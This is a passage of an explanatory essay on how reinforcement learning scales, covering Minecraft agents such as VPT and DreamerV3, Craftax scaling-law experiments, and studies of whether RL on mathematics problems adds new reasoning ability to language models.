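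Douglas's own explanation for why AlphaZero didn't lead directly to general AI is that it had no way to get its first rewards in the real world. In Go, self-play and a rulebook provided those rewards. An untrained network asked to repair software has neither, so it would have to produce a working change by chance.

Neither AlphaZero nor OpenAI Five had to learn a language or any facts about the world outside the game. Everything AlphaZero needed to know about Go followed from a short set of rules, so in principle it could learn all of it by playing enough. No amount of play inside a simulator can teach a program what a customer meant by an ambiguous email, or which drugs interact badly, unless somebody has built that knowledge into the simulator.

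## Minecraft and Craftax: similar games with and without prior knowledge

When two beginners play Go, one of them always wins, so even an untrained program gets a result to learn from. In Minecraft, a video game about gathering and building in a world made of blocks, an untrained program can wander for hours without achieving anything, which leaves it nothing to learn from. Researchers have long used the goal of getting a diamond in Minecraft to test whether RL can overcome this problem.

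Diamonds lie deep underground, and a player needs a series of tools to mine one. The player chops logs from a tree, turns them into planks, makes sticks and a crafting table from the planks, and builds a wooden pickaxe. That pickaxe can mine cobblestone for a stone pickaxe and a furnace. The stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, which the furnace smelts into ingots for an iron pickaxe, and the iron pickaxe can mine diamonds. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get a diamond.

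OpenAI built a program that learned from 70,000 hours of video of people playing Minecraft before it began RL. Google DeepMind later built one that started from random weights and learned to get diamonds. The two teams used quite different versions of the task, so comparing their results doesn't directly test how much prior knowledge helps.

### Why chance almost never produces a log

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's program the mouse and keyboard controls that people use, with 20 decisions a second. To get a log, the first item on the list, a player already facing a tree has to keep attacking it for 60 decisions in a row. If a program has a 50% chance of pressing the attack button at each decision, the probabilities multiply as in the 20-step example, and it succeeds with probability (1/2)^60, or about once in 10^18 tries. If it stood at a tree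 and pressed buttons this way for 16.8 billion frames, the length of OpenAI's RL runs, it would have less than one chance in 100 million of getting a log.

That figure depends on the controls as much as on the game. A program would get logs far more often if it tended to repeat its last action, or if its attack command lasted three seconds.

People often need more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after they have made the iron pickaxe. Rewards for intermediate items can also encourage actions that make later items harder to get. The quickest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down as soon as the wooden pickaxe is ready, but this leaves behind the crafting table that the player needs for the stone pickaxe.

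### Learning to play from video

There is a huge amount of Minecraft video on the internet, but the videos don't record which buttons the players pressed. Baker and colleagues filled in the missing actions in three stages.

The researchers first paid contractors to play Minecraft while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that works out which action a player took at each moment from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the action's result. The model identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly.

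Then they collected about 270,000 hours of video, kept the 70,000 hours that showed ordinary play without logos or other clutter, and used the inverse dynamics model to label every frame with an action. They trained a second network to predict each action from earlier frames alone, much as a language model is pretrained to predict words, but with keypresses and mouse movements instead. The second network had half a billion parameters and trained for about nine days on 720 V100 GPUs.

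Without any RL, the resulting model chopped trees, made planks and sometimes built a crafting table. It built 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors.

Contractors earned $20 an hour and cost the project about $160,000, although Baker and colleagues found that around $2,000 of labeled play would have been enough to make the videos usable for training. Recording 70,000 hours of video at the contractors' rate would have cost $1.4 million. The project got the videos free because many people enjoy filming themselves playing Minecraft, but that isn't true of most work a company might want to automate.

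### The same rewards with and without pretraining

For the RL stage, OpenAI set the goal of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting in a new world. This takes three diamonds, and people usually need over 20 minutes. The program earned rewards for 15 kinds of item, from an eighth of a point for each log to 8 points for a diamond pickaxe. Baker and colleagues used a smaller pretrained model with 248 million parameters and an algorithm closely related to PPO, which OpenAI Five used. They ran about 1.4 million attempts over six days on 80 graphics processors and 56,719 ordinary processors, which mostly ran the game. (Their appendix puts this at 16.8 billion frames and their main text at about 14 billion.)

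They compared several starting points under these rewards.

| Start of RL | Final reward | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost none | Sticks now and then, from broken leaves; no reliable logs |
| Pretrained on all the videos | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces, but no iron ingots |
| Pretrained, then trained further on videos of the early game | About 25 | A diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of attempts |

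The third program made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of attempts and found diamonds in almost 20%. People with the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57% of attempts and found diamonds in 15%, but they made a diamond pickaxe more often than the program did, in 12% of attempts.

The comparison slightly favours pretraining, because the pretrained models used extra compute before RL. Pretraining the half-billion-parameter model took about 6,500 GPU-days, and the smaller model, with half the parameters and half as many passes over the data, probably took about a quarter of that. RL took 480 GPU-days. If the random-weights run had been given the pretraining compute too, it might have run four or five times as long, which would make no difference when a log turns up once in 10^18 tries. Each result comes from a single run, but the gap is too wide to be luck.

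Baker and colleagues showed only that learning the task from scratch would take too much compute with these controls, these rewards and this algorithm, although they describe it as impossible.

The program that stalled at iron ingots is more informative about language models than the one that started from scratch. It could already collect ore and build a furnace. Baker and colleagues think it failed because the pretrained model was so unlikely to smelt an ingot, even when it had everything it needed. They then trained that model further on the opening minutes of videos already in its training data. They observed no new behaviour afterwards, only more of the existing behaviour, such as 2.5 times as many crafting tables. Yet RL from that starting point reached diamonds. Whether running RL longer helps can depend on quite small differences in what the model tends to do at the start.

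It is hard to predict which prior will help most. In preliminary tests with somewhat different settings, a model trained on recordings of contractors building houses learned faster at first. The model trained on early-game videos overtook it only after 800,000 attempts, so in a shorter experiment the house-building model would have wrongly seemed the better choice.

RL can also erase prior knowledge before that knowledge leads to any reward. In a further run, Baker and colleagues removed a penalty that had kept the program's behaviour close to that of the pretrained model. The program then learned to collect logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, but stalled after 100,000 attempts. They attribute this to RL overwriting skills such as making pickaxes while it was still reinforcing the chopping of trees. The updates preserve only skills that already produce rewards, so the program can lose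 a skill it needs for a later step before it reaches that step.

### How DreamerV3 learned without human play

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) introduced DreamerV3 in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. They believe it was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data or a curriculum. Earlier attempts had needed one or the other. For example, *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021) used software to choose which Minecraft item to practise next, based on how fast the program's success rate on each item was changing.

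DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. An encoder compresses the current image and other observations into a short code. A second network takes the code and an action and predicts the next code, the reward, and whether the game continues. A decoder has to rebuild the image from the code, so the code must keep most of what is on the screen.

The program then practises inside this model. It starts from a stored moment of real play and predicts the next 15 steps. One network, the actor, chooses the actions in those steps. Another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow, including reward beyond the 15 steps. The actor learns to favour actions that lead to more reward than the critic estimated. In the real game, the actor picks each action without the search that AlphaGo Zero ran before every move.

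The world model helps because it learns from every frame, including the long stretches in which the program earns no reward. This resembles pretraining on text, except that the program has to generate its own data by playing. On 14 other tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3 depended mainly on learning to reconstruct its observations, and much less on learning to predict rewards. DreamerV3 also trains on each stored step about 32 times, whereas reusing data even a few times slowed OpenAI Five's learning.

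*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the preprint of the same work, describes the Minecraft runs in detail. Ten programs each played for 100 million steps, which is 58 days of play at 20 steps a second. Each trained for about nine days on a single A100 graphics processor, with 64 copies of the game running at once. All ten found at least one diamond, but even at the end of training they found one in only 0.4% of attempts. A person, who needs 20 to 30 minutes to find a diamond, is still far more efficient, as Scientific American (2025) pointed out.

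### What the better algorithm replaced

DreamerV3 had no human examples, but Hafner and colleagues helped it by rewarding intermediate steps. In each attempt, it received one point the first time it obtained each of 12 items, from a log to the diamond. This breaks one very long search into 12 shorter ones.

They also changed the game:

- DreamerV3 crafted items with single commands, while OpenAI's program had to drag them around a menu with the mouse.
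- They adopted an earlier project's setting for breaking blocks, because a program that chooses actions at random has trouble holding a key down for long.
- The jump key stayed pressed for a fifth of a second, since a single step was too short to trigger a jump.
- An attempt no longer ended when the program broke the diamond ore, which had sometimes happened before it could pick up the diamond.

DreamerV3 also received its inventory as a list of numbers, which OpenAI's program had to read from the screen.

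Results from the standard algorithms that Hafner and colleagues ran for comparison show how much these changes mattered. None found a diamond, but out of roughly 12 points, IMPALA averaged 7.1, Rainbow 6.3 and PPO 5.1, against 9.1 for DreamerV3. PPO has no world model and started from random weights, yet it typically got about five items in 100 million steps of the altered game. OpenAI's random-weights program, which used a close relative of PPO, could not reliably collect the first item in 168 times as many frames of the ordinary game.

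So something other than the world model must have made the first few items learnable. It was probably mostly the easier controls and the inventory readout, although the two experiments also differed in their rewards and network sizes. The world model accounts for the later part of the chain, from around the iron tools to the diamond. There it replaced guidance that people had previously supplied through videos or a curriculum, using one graphics processor. It didn't replace the milestone rewards or the altered controls, and we can't tell from these runs whether it would find a diamond without them.

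For the same reason, Hafner and colleagues' comparison of their one graphics processor with OpenAI's 720 overstates how much compute their algorithm saved. OpenAI's program solved a harder version of the task and found diamonds about 50 times as often, even though its attempts were a third as long.

The next version of Dreamer, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), went back to using human play. Dreamer 4 learns its world model from recorded Minecraft games, imitates the players, and then improves through RL inside the model. A sequence of prompts guides it through the intermediate tasks needed to get a diamond. A team that wants a capable Minecraft player and already has the recordings has little reason not to use them.

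### Craftax: a plain algorithm with far more experience

DreamerV3 shows what a better algorithm can do with a modest amount of compute. A study from October 2026 took almost the opposite approach, training an old algorithm on far more experience.

Craftax is a simplified, grid-based relative of Minecraft in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights through a series of underground levels. It runs so fast that researchers can train agents on billions of frames. *Craftax* (2024), which introduced the game, reported that existing RL algorithms could not solve it.

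Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained a program on Craftax from random weights with A2C, an algorithm from 2016. Like DreamerV3, A2C trains an actor and a critic, but it has no world model and learns only from real play. With 10^19 FLOP of training, it reached 54.0% of the maximum score. The previous best published result was 20.6%.

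The new program trained on 135 billion frames and the earlier one on 4 billion. A machine that had to act in real time would need centuries to collect 135 billion frames. Zheng and colleagues say they did not try to use less data, because they wanted the best result for a given amount of compute. The two programs also used different networks and algorithms, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the 34-fold increase in frames.

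The run used only about an eighth of a petaflop/s-day of compute for its network, compared with 770 for OpenAI Five's updates. This is also less than the 2 × 10^19 FLOP that, by the earlier arithmetic, a large language model would need to get one success at a rate of one in 10,000. Craftax needs only a small network, which uses about 74 million FLOP per frame.

The preparation used more compute than the final run. To test their predictions, Zheng and colleagues trained networks of ten sizes ten times each at 10^18 FLOP, which took ten times the compute of a single final run. Their search for good settings at 10^17 FLOP used about the same amount. As with OpenAI Five, repeating the success would take much less compute than finding out how to achieve it. A university group with access to a few modern chips could still easily have done all of this work.

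This is good evidence for Douglas's side of the dispute. Craftax's creators said the game was beyond existing algorithms, yet an algorithm that was already eight years old at the time later partly solved it. But Craftax suits RL in ways that ordinary work doesn't. It gives points for many separate achievements, some of them easy, and the program never has to wait.

### Measuring progress when nobody wins

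Zheng and colleagues also wanted to know whether small runs could predict the results of large ones. This is difficult in a single-player game because the score can climb unevenly even if the program improves steadily. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) illustrates the problem with StarPilot, a simple shooting game in which a player gets 1 point for each enemy destroyed and 10 for reaching the end of the level. Getting to 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but a player who can do that needs little more skill to reach 15 or 20.

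Hilton and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring performance in units of compute. They defined a program's intrinsic performance as the least compute that any network size they tested needed to reach the same score. Progress then follows a smooth curve, but the curve can't be used to predict a larger run's score, because nobody knows how much compute is needed for a score that no run has reached yet.

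Zheng and colleagues instead turned the single-player game into a tournament. They set aside 1,024 game worlds and had every trained program play all of them. For each pair of programs, the one with the higher score in a given world won that world, and a tie counted as half a win. From the win rates they calculated Elo ratings, with random play fixed at zero. On the usual Elo scale,

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating)/400))

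For Craftax, they fitted this line to runs between 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP:

Elo = 223.86 × log₁₀(compute) − 1987

Each tenfold increase in compute should therefore add about 224 points, so a program with ten times the compute should get the higher score in about 78% of worlds. The fitted line was then checked against larger runs, as was a line for StarPilot with a gain of 241 points.

| Game and compute | Predicted Elo | Achieved Elo |
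|---|---|---|
| Craftax, 10^18 FLOP | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax, 10^19 FLOP | 2,267 | 2,186 |
| StarPilot, 10^18 FLOP | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| StarPilot, 10^19 FLOP | 1,393 | 1,312 |

At 10^19 FLOP, the Craftax program's rating was 81 points below the prediction. A program with the predicted rating would have beaten it in about 61% of worlds, compared with 50% if the prediction had been perfect. This is fairly accurate for a forecast across two orders of magnitude. The error looks larger in terms of compute, because the fitted line reaches the program's actual rating at less than half of 10^19 FLOP.

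The last tenfold increase in compute added only about 98 points in Craftax, less than half the fitted gain, and about 202 in StarPilot. These gains may look smaller partly because the 10^18 scores are the best across many network sizes, while the team tried only one size at 10^19. That can't explain much of the shortfall in Craftax, where the predicted size did nearly as well as the best one at 10^18. The returns to compute may be starting to fall, but one configuration per game, run ten times, isn't enough to establish that.

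A more basic problem is that an Elo rating doesn't measure what a program can do. A company considering spending ten times as much wants to know whether the new system will finish the job, and a forecast that it will beat the old one in 78% of worlds doesn't settle that. Zheng and colleagues tried to fit a similar line to the ordinary Craftax score, but it fit even the small runs badly and was far off at 10^18 FLOP. They could forecast that the program would improve, and roughly by how much relative to its predecessors, but not that its score would reach 54.0%.

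### Longer runs also need larger networks

The Craftax program used a larger network and larger batches as well as training for longer. Zheng and colleagues found that the best network size grew with compute to the power of 0.43. By that rule, with ten times the compute, the best network should need 2.7 times as much arithmetic per frame and train on 3.7 times as many frames. Only training the small network from their early tests for longer would have produced worse results for the same compute.

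Hilton and colleagues had reached a similar result earlier, in three simple video games, a one-against-one version of Dota 2 and a digit-recognition task. With N for the size of the network, E for the number of steps played and I for intrinsic performance, their formula is

I^(−β) = (N₀/N)^a + (E₀/E)^b

where the other symbols are positive constants fitted for each game. A small network makes the first term large, and a short run makes the second one large. As the run gets longer, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first doesn't change. Performance then approaches a ceiling that depends on the size of the network. For a fixed network, this gives a fairly clear answer to the question of whether RL can simply run longer: it can, with less and less to show for it. Hilton and colleagues warn that their exact exponents are unreliable, but the general pattern agrees with what Jones found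 in Hex.

Their formula can also be extended to an infinitely large network, which gives a rough idea of how much prior knowledge helps. On a slowed-down StarPilot, a person scores about 20 after a few games. The infinite network would need 18 million steps to reach that score, around 10,000 times as many as the person. For Dota 2, the crude estimate is 100 to 1,000 times as much play as a person needs. Part of the gap reflects what people already know, and Hilton and colleagues expect the gap to be smaller for pretrained models.

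### When the smaller network did better

Larger compute budgets usually favour larger networks, but Zheng and colleagues found an exception in Craftax. When they compared two network sizes at several budgets, the larger did better at 10^14 FLOP, the smaller at 3 × 10^14, and the larger again at 10^15.

Their explanation starts with a rule of the game. On most levels, the player must defeat at least eight enemies before the door to the next level opens. On the first level the door to the dungeon is always open, so fighting earns points but isn't necessary. The door is in the middle of a mountain, surrounded by stone, and is harder to reach than an enemy is to kill. Programs therefore learn to fight first. Entering the dungeon earns more points, so they later learn to head there and avoid fights on the way.

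Zheng and colleagues conjecture that at that stage the program exchanges one skill for another and doesn't yet need to retain both. The larger network's extra capacity is then of little use, while the smaller network has seen more frames for the same compute. Once the program has to combine skills again, the larger network's capacity starts to help. The changes in success rates for fighting and for entering the dungeon fit this account.

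They connect it to ray interference, which *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) had described seven years earlier. An RL program produces its own training data, so if it is already fairly good at one skill, it uses that skill often and most of its updates concern that skill. It gets few chances to learn a second skill, and because both depend on the same weights, the frequent updates can undo progress from the rare ones. Under certain conditions, the program then learns one skill at a time, with a plateau before each new one, even when learning them together would be faster. Pretraining on a fixed body of text doesn't have this problem, because what the model learns doesn't affect which text it trains on next.

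A flat curve is therefore an even poorer guide than it first appeared, because the program may improve again once the next skill starts to produce rewards. Someone who tested the two Craftax networks only at 3 × 10^14 FLOP would have chosen the smaller one, even though the larger one did better at every higher budget.

Zheng and colleagues argue from this that no single scaling law is likely to hold for every RL environment. Their evidence covers only a narrow range of budgets in one game with one algorithm, and their overall trend still predicted the larger runs quite well. But the exception came from an ordinary detail of the rules, an open door on the first level, and most new domains could plausibly contain something similar. A developer would then have to measure the trend separately in each domain, which is possible only if small runs already earn rewards there.

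The fitted curves also leave out the stage at which OpenAI's random-weights program got stuck, so OpenAI couldn't have used them to predict how long the program would need to collect its first log. Hilton and colleagues dropped the first sixty-fourth of training from most of their fits because it didn't follow the formula. They also note that their analysis of longer tasks assumes the program gets useful feedback without having to search for it.

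## Language models and mathematics: what longer training adds

The Craftax program had to discover everything by playing. A language model that begins RL on mathematics problems has already trained on a huge amount of mathematical text, including worked solutions, so some of its first attempts succeed. Software can check the final answers, and an attempt takes only as long as the chips take to generate the text. Few domains suit RL better, so mathematics is a good place to find out what happens when training continues.

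During RL training, scores rise for a long time and then flatten at a level that depends on the model, the problems and the training method. Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches models to solve problems they couldn't solve before, or mostly makes them solve on the first try problems they could already solve given many tries.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how RL on language models improves with compute. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.) One run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, took 100,000 GPU-hours.

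The model first learned to imitate written-out reasoning, and then RL began. For each problem it could write about 12,000 tokens of reasoning, followed by a solution, and a program checked the final answer. In the standard setup, each update used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each. Khatri and colleagues kept 1,000 problems out of training and regularly measured the pass rate on them, meaning the share of attempts that succeeded. They found that it followed this curve:

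R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, and R is the pass rate at that point. R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling, so A − R₀ is the most this kind of training can improve the pass rate. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of that improvement. B sets how steeply the curve climbs around the midpoint.

If B = 1, for example, the model has made 50% of the possible gain when C equals Cmid, 91% (1/1.1) at ten times that compute, and 99% (1/1.01) at a hundred times. The first tenfold increase after the midpoint therefore adds 41% of the possible gain, and the second adds 8%.

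For the 100,000 GPU-hour run, the fitted values were A = 0.645, Cmid = 10,909 GPU-hours and B = 1.70. By that curve, the model had made about 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and about 98% after 100,000. Using ten times more compute than the full run would raise the pass rate by less than 1.5 percentage points, and the model would still fail on more than a third of its attempts.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and it closely predicted the second half. Doubling the compute is a short extrapolation, though, compared with the hundredfold one that Zheng and colleagues tried in Craftax. The forecast also depended heavily on the choice of formula. A power law fitted to the same first half predicted that the pass rate would eventually reach 100%.

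### What moves the ceiling

Each ceiling applies to one model trained on one set of problems with one method. Khatri and colleagues changed parts of their method, ScaleRL, to test the effect of each.

| Run | Ceiling (A) | GPU-hours to half the gain (Cmid) |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| With room for about 32,000 tokens per attempt | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| With much larger batches (the 100,000-hour run) | 0.645 | 10,909 |
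| With a larger model, Llama-4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

The ceiling varied by up to 0.015 between repeated runs, so these differences are probably real. Longer attempts and larger batches both raised the ceiling, but the model needed over four times as much compute to get halfway to it. A developer who compared the runs early would therefore have picked one with a lower ceiling. The larger model did best, and it overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute, not counting the compute used for pretraining.

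One of the biggest improvements came from fixing a rounding problem. Large RL systems use one program to generate attempts quickly and another to calculate the updates. The two give slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the update depends on the ratio of those probabilities, so small errors can distort training. In an early version of their method, Khatri and colleagues made both programs use more precise numbers in the network's last layer, and the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. In the finished version, the fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped the larger one.

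A team without that fix could have seen its curve flatten at 0.52 and concluded that the model had reached its limit. This supports Douglas's insistence on "the right algorithm", and also shows how hard it is to tell whether an algorithm is the right one.

Some methods couldn't run longer. A standard version of GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more attempts hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Runs with small batches stopped improving on separate benchmarks while their score on the held-out problems was still rising, so even a smooth rise in that score can overstate what a longer run achieves.

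Longer runs in these experiments also made more passes over the same set of about 53,000 problems. One pass took roughly 1,500 GPU-hours in the standard setup, so a 16,000 GPU-hour run went through the set about ten times, skipping problems the model had already mastered. Khatri and colleagues did not test whether a steady supply of new and harder problems would raise the ceiling, so their curve shows how much a model can gain from a particular set of problems rather than how far RL can go in mathematics.

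### Bigger models and repeated problems

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared models of very different sizes. They trained models from the Qwen2.5 family, with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They fitted the results with

log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

where L is the share of test problems that the model gets wrong, C is compute, N is the number of parameters, and E(N) sets the height of the line. The slope k(N) measures how efficiently a model of that size learns. If k were 0.1, for instance, ten times more compute would remove about a fifth of the errors.

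Larger models learned more efficiently, but with diminishing returns:

k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N₀/N)

A model with N₀ parameters learns half as efficiently as an infinitely large one, and a model ten times bigger learns 91% as efficiently. Tan and colleagues found that the benefit of size shrank noticeably beyond 32 billion parameters. With small amounts of compute, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion-parameter one because each step used less compute, so it could take more steps.

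Unlike the ScaleRL curve, this formula has no ceiling, so it predicts that a model of any size will stop making mistakes if it is trained with enough compute. Khatri and colleagues got the same wrong prediction from their power law, and the error became obvious only in a much longer run. The formula probably describes the steep part of training and fails later.

Tan and colleagues also tested the effect of repeating problems. They kept the total amount of training the same but used smaller sets of problems, going over each set more times. Using the same problems up to 25 times made no significant difference. At 100 times, the model clearly overfitted, meaning it got worse on problems outside the training set. So repetition is unlikely to have caused the ceilings in ScaleRL's shorter runs, though it could have contributed in the longest one.

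Training improved the models on mathematics benchmarks of every difficulty, but barely at all on programming and science questions, and the larger models got worse at a type of logic puzzle. The spillover that raises success rates on hard problems seems to occur within a domain. These results give little reason to expect that a longer run on mathematics would help a model get started in a new domain.

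### More attempts or more steps

A developer with more compute can also spend it on something other than more steps. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measured the cost of an RL run by the total number of attempts:

C = B × n × M

B is the number of problems in each update, n the number of attempts at each problem, and M the number of updates. Suppose the budget is a million attempts and each update uses 32 problems. The model then gets about 3,900 updates with 8 attempts per problem, but only 61 with 512.

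In experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours, Cheng and colleagues found that the best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. Runs with few attempts improved quickly at first and then stalled, while those with more attempts improved for longer. On problems that the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best number rose to 512. They tested up to 2,048 attempts and found no further benefit.

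The best group size levelled off earlier on a set of hard problems, where the starting model succeeded in at most one of 16 attempts. Larger groups are more likely to include a rare success, but very large ones used much of the budget on problems that the model still never solved. With smaller groups, the model got more updates on the problems where it was making progress.

The best number of attempts per update also depended on the developer's goal. On the hard set, more attempts helped the model solve a wider range of problems at least once in four tries, while fewer attempts worked better for getting all four tries right on a problem.

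Khatri and colleagues found that the number of attempts per problem hardly mattered. But they compared only 8 to 32 attempts and kept the total batch size fixed, so more attempts meant fewer problems in each update. They expected that larger batches might show clearer differences. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that at some point, just adding steps stops being the best use of compute.

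More attempts per problem couldn't make up for a shortage of problems either. The best group size reached 512 attempts per problem with 6,000 training problems, but only 256 with 500 problems, where larger groups made the model overfit.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

These curves all measure how often a model succeeds, so they don't show whether training lets it solve problems it couldn't solve before. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by giving the original models many more tries. The Tsinghua University study, which Patel raised with Douglas, was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

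"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" (2025) compared RL-trained models from other teams with the models they started from. The measure was pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts. At k = 1, the trained models did better, in some cases by nearly 30 percentage points. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did.

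RL can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a test has 100 problems and the base model solves each of them with probability 5%. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. After RL, the model solves 60 of the problems 95% of the time and each of the other 40 only once in 10,000 attempts. Its pass@1 has risen to 57%, but its pass@256 has fallen to about 61%.

The trained model is much better to use, but it may not be a better starting point for more RL, because it now almost never solves the 40 neglected problems and so would have few successes on them to learn from.

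Yue and colleagues concluded that RL made the models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, widened the range of problems the learning model could solve.

They limited this conclusion to current methods and suggested that scaling up RL might change it. Douglas complained that the training runs were too small to settle the question, and one of the programming models they tested had indeed trained for only 832 steps. The ScaleRL run lasted about 7,400 steps, but its published results concern average success rates, so it can't settle the question either.

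### What a large k can and cannot prove

If a base model solves a problem within 128 attempts, its success rate on that problem is high enough for RL to work. This was true of most of the problems Yue and colleagues tested.

The opposite result is less conclusive. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of 1%. If RL then raises that rate to 50%, the model will appear to have gained a new ability, although it may only have become more reliable. Raising k wouldn't settle the matter because, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random tokens would succeed eventually. Whether an ability counts as new or just very rare therefore depends on how many attempts the test allows.

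Lucky guesses are another problem, since the checker tests only the final answer. In AIME, an American mathematics competition that many of these studies use, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 23% chance of solving a given problem within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. They found valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest problems the base model had solved in a school-level set, and for five of six AIME problems. Results were similar in programming, where guessing hardly ever works because a solution has to pass a series of tests.

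So the base models really could solve most of these problems. But pass@k also assumes that somebody can pick out the one correct answer among many wrong ones, which is easy only when there is an answer key, as there is for a benchmark. A base model that is right once in 128 attempts is of little use to a company that wants to solve a problem with no known answer.

Reliability also matters more as tasks get longer. In the earlier example of a task with 20 independent steps, a model that gets each step right 1% of the time completes the task once in 10^40 attempts on average. If RL raises each step to 90%, the model completes the task about 12% of the time. RL has added no new step, but the model can now do a task that it could never have completed in practice. Even if Yue and colleagues are right about single problems, RL could still produce new abilities this way.

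### Why the range of solvable problems can shrink

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, tracked models through training to see when they stop being able to solve problems they once could. Average pass@1 on four mathematics benchmarks kept rising, but after about 300 steps pass@256 fell below the base model's and kept falling.

Their explanation is that learning to solve one problem can interfere with another. When the model trains on one attempt, the log-probability that it gives to a solution of a different problem changes by approximately

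η × K × A

where η is the learning rate (the size of the update) and A is the advantage of the attempt, positive for a success and negative for a failure. K measures how similarly the two solutions depend on the model's weights. If K is positive, reinforcing one solution makes the other more likely too. This is the useful kind of spillover. If K is negative, reinforcing the first solution makes the second less likely. Punishing a failed attempt can also do harm, because it makes correct solutions that resemble it less likely.

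Nguyen and colleagues found that the harmful effects grew as training went on. Most of the successes came from problems the base model often solved, so those problems shaped most of the updates. Problems it rarely solved produced few successes to counteract the interference, and the model became even less likely to solve them. This resembles the ray interference that Zheng and colleagues suspected in Craftax.

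This decline can be avoided. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a model only on problems it rarely solved, with a penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour, and its pass@k rose throughout training. Cheng and colleagues found that larger groups of attempts also spread progress more evenly across problems. But when they trained a model only on problems it had failed 128 times in a row, it got much worse at easy ones. Mixing in easy problems largely prevented this.

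### What changed inside the model

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of RL inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which people can interpret. They trained a single autoencoder on a small Qwen model at several stages of RL so they could follow the same features over time.

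Most of the early change was in how the model laid out its answers. Features for line breaks, arithmetic signs and new steps became stronger. The RL reward required the model to put its answer inside a particular marker, which it rarely did at first. After a short period of RL, the share of answers that were both correct and properly marked rose from 5% to 17.5%. When unmarked answers also counted, the score rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%, which could be chance. Du and colleagues produced about the same improvement without RL by artificially strengthening those features in the original model.

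Simple prompting also raised scores a lot. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, a base model scored 39.6%. A few worked examples in the prompt raised this to 74.8%, and RL raised it to 76.0%. On a harder set, worked examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, and RL raised it to 61.4%. Some of the improvement in RL curves, especially near the start, comes from the model learning what kind of answer the checker accepts.

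Du and colleagues then examined 29 GSM8K problems that a base model got wrong when it chose the most likely token at every step, but got right after RL. When they let the base model try each problem 64 times with some randomness, it solved all 29. But the base model solved these problems in 23.5% of single attempts. They were easy problems on which its most likely answer happened to be wrong, so the result is little evidence about problems near the limit of its ability.

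Longer training seemed to help in one experiment, even after scores had stopped rising. Du and colleagues traced the plateau to the common practice of gradually reducing the learning rate towards zero, which had made the updates too small. They continued for 2,000 more steps with a constant learning rate, and accuracy with unmarked answers included rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. A developer who stopped training at the plateau would have missed this gain. Its true size is uncertain, however, because the scores are consistent with a test of about 120 questions, in which case the gain is 13 more correct answers.

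### Longer runs and a little outside help

The best-known evidence that longer RL can add ability comes from ProRL, an NVIDIA project. According to Khatri and colleagues, NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. The developers reported that the model learned ways of solving problems that the starting model lacked. A second version, ProRL v2, continued past 3,000 steps. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model had been weakest.

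That pattern would help explain why the studies disagree. Yue and colleagues tested mostly mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers well, so a base model will find most of the solutions if given enough tries. RL has more to add on tasks the base model has seen less of, as long as the model has some successes to start with.

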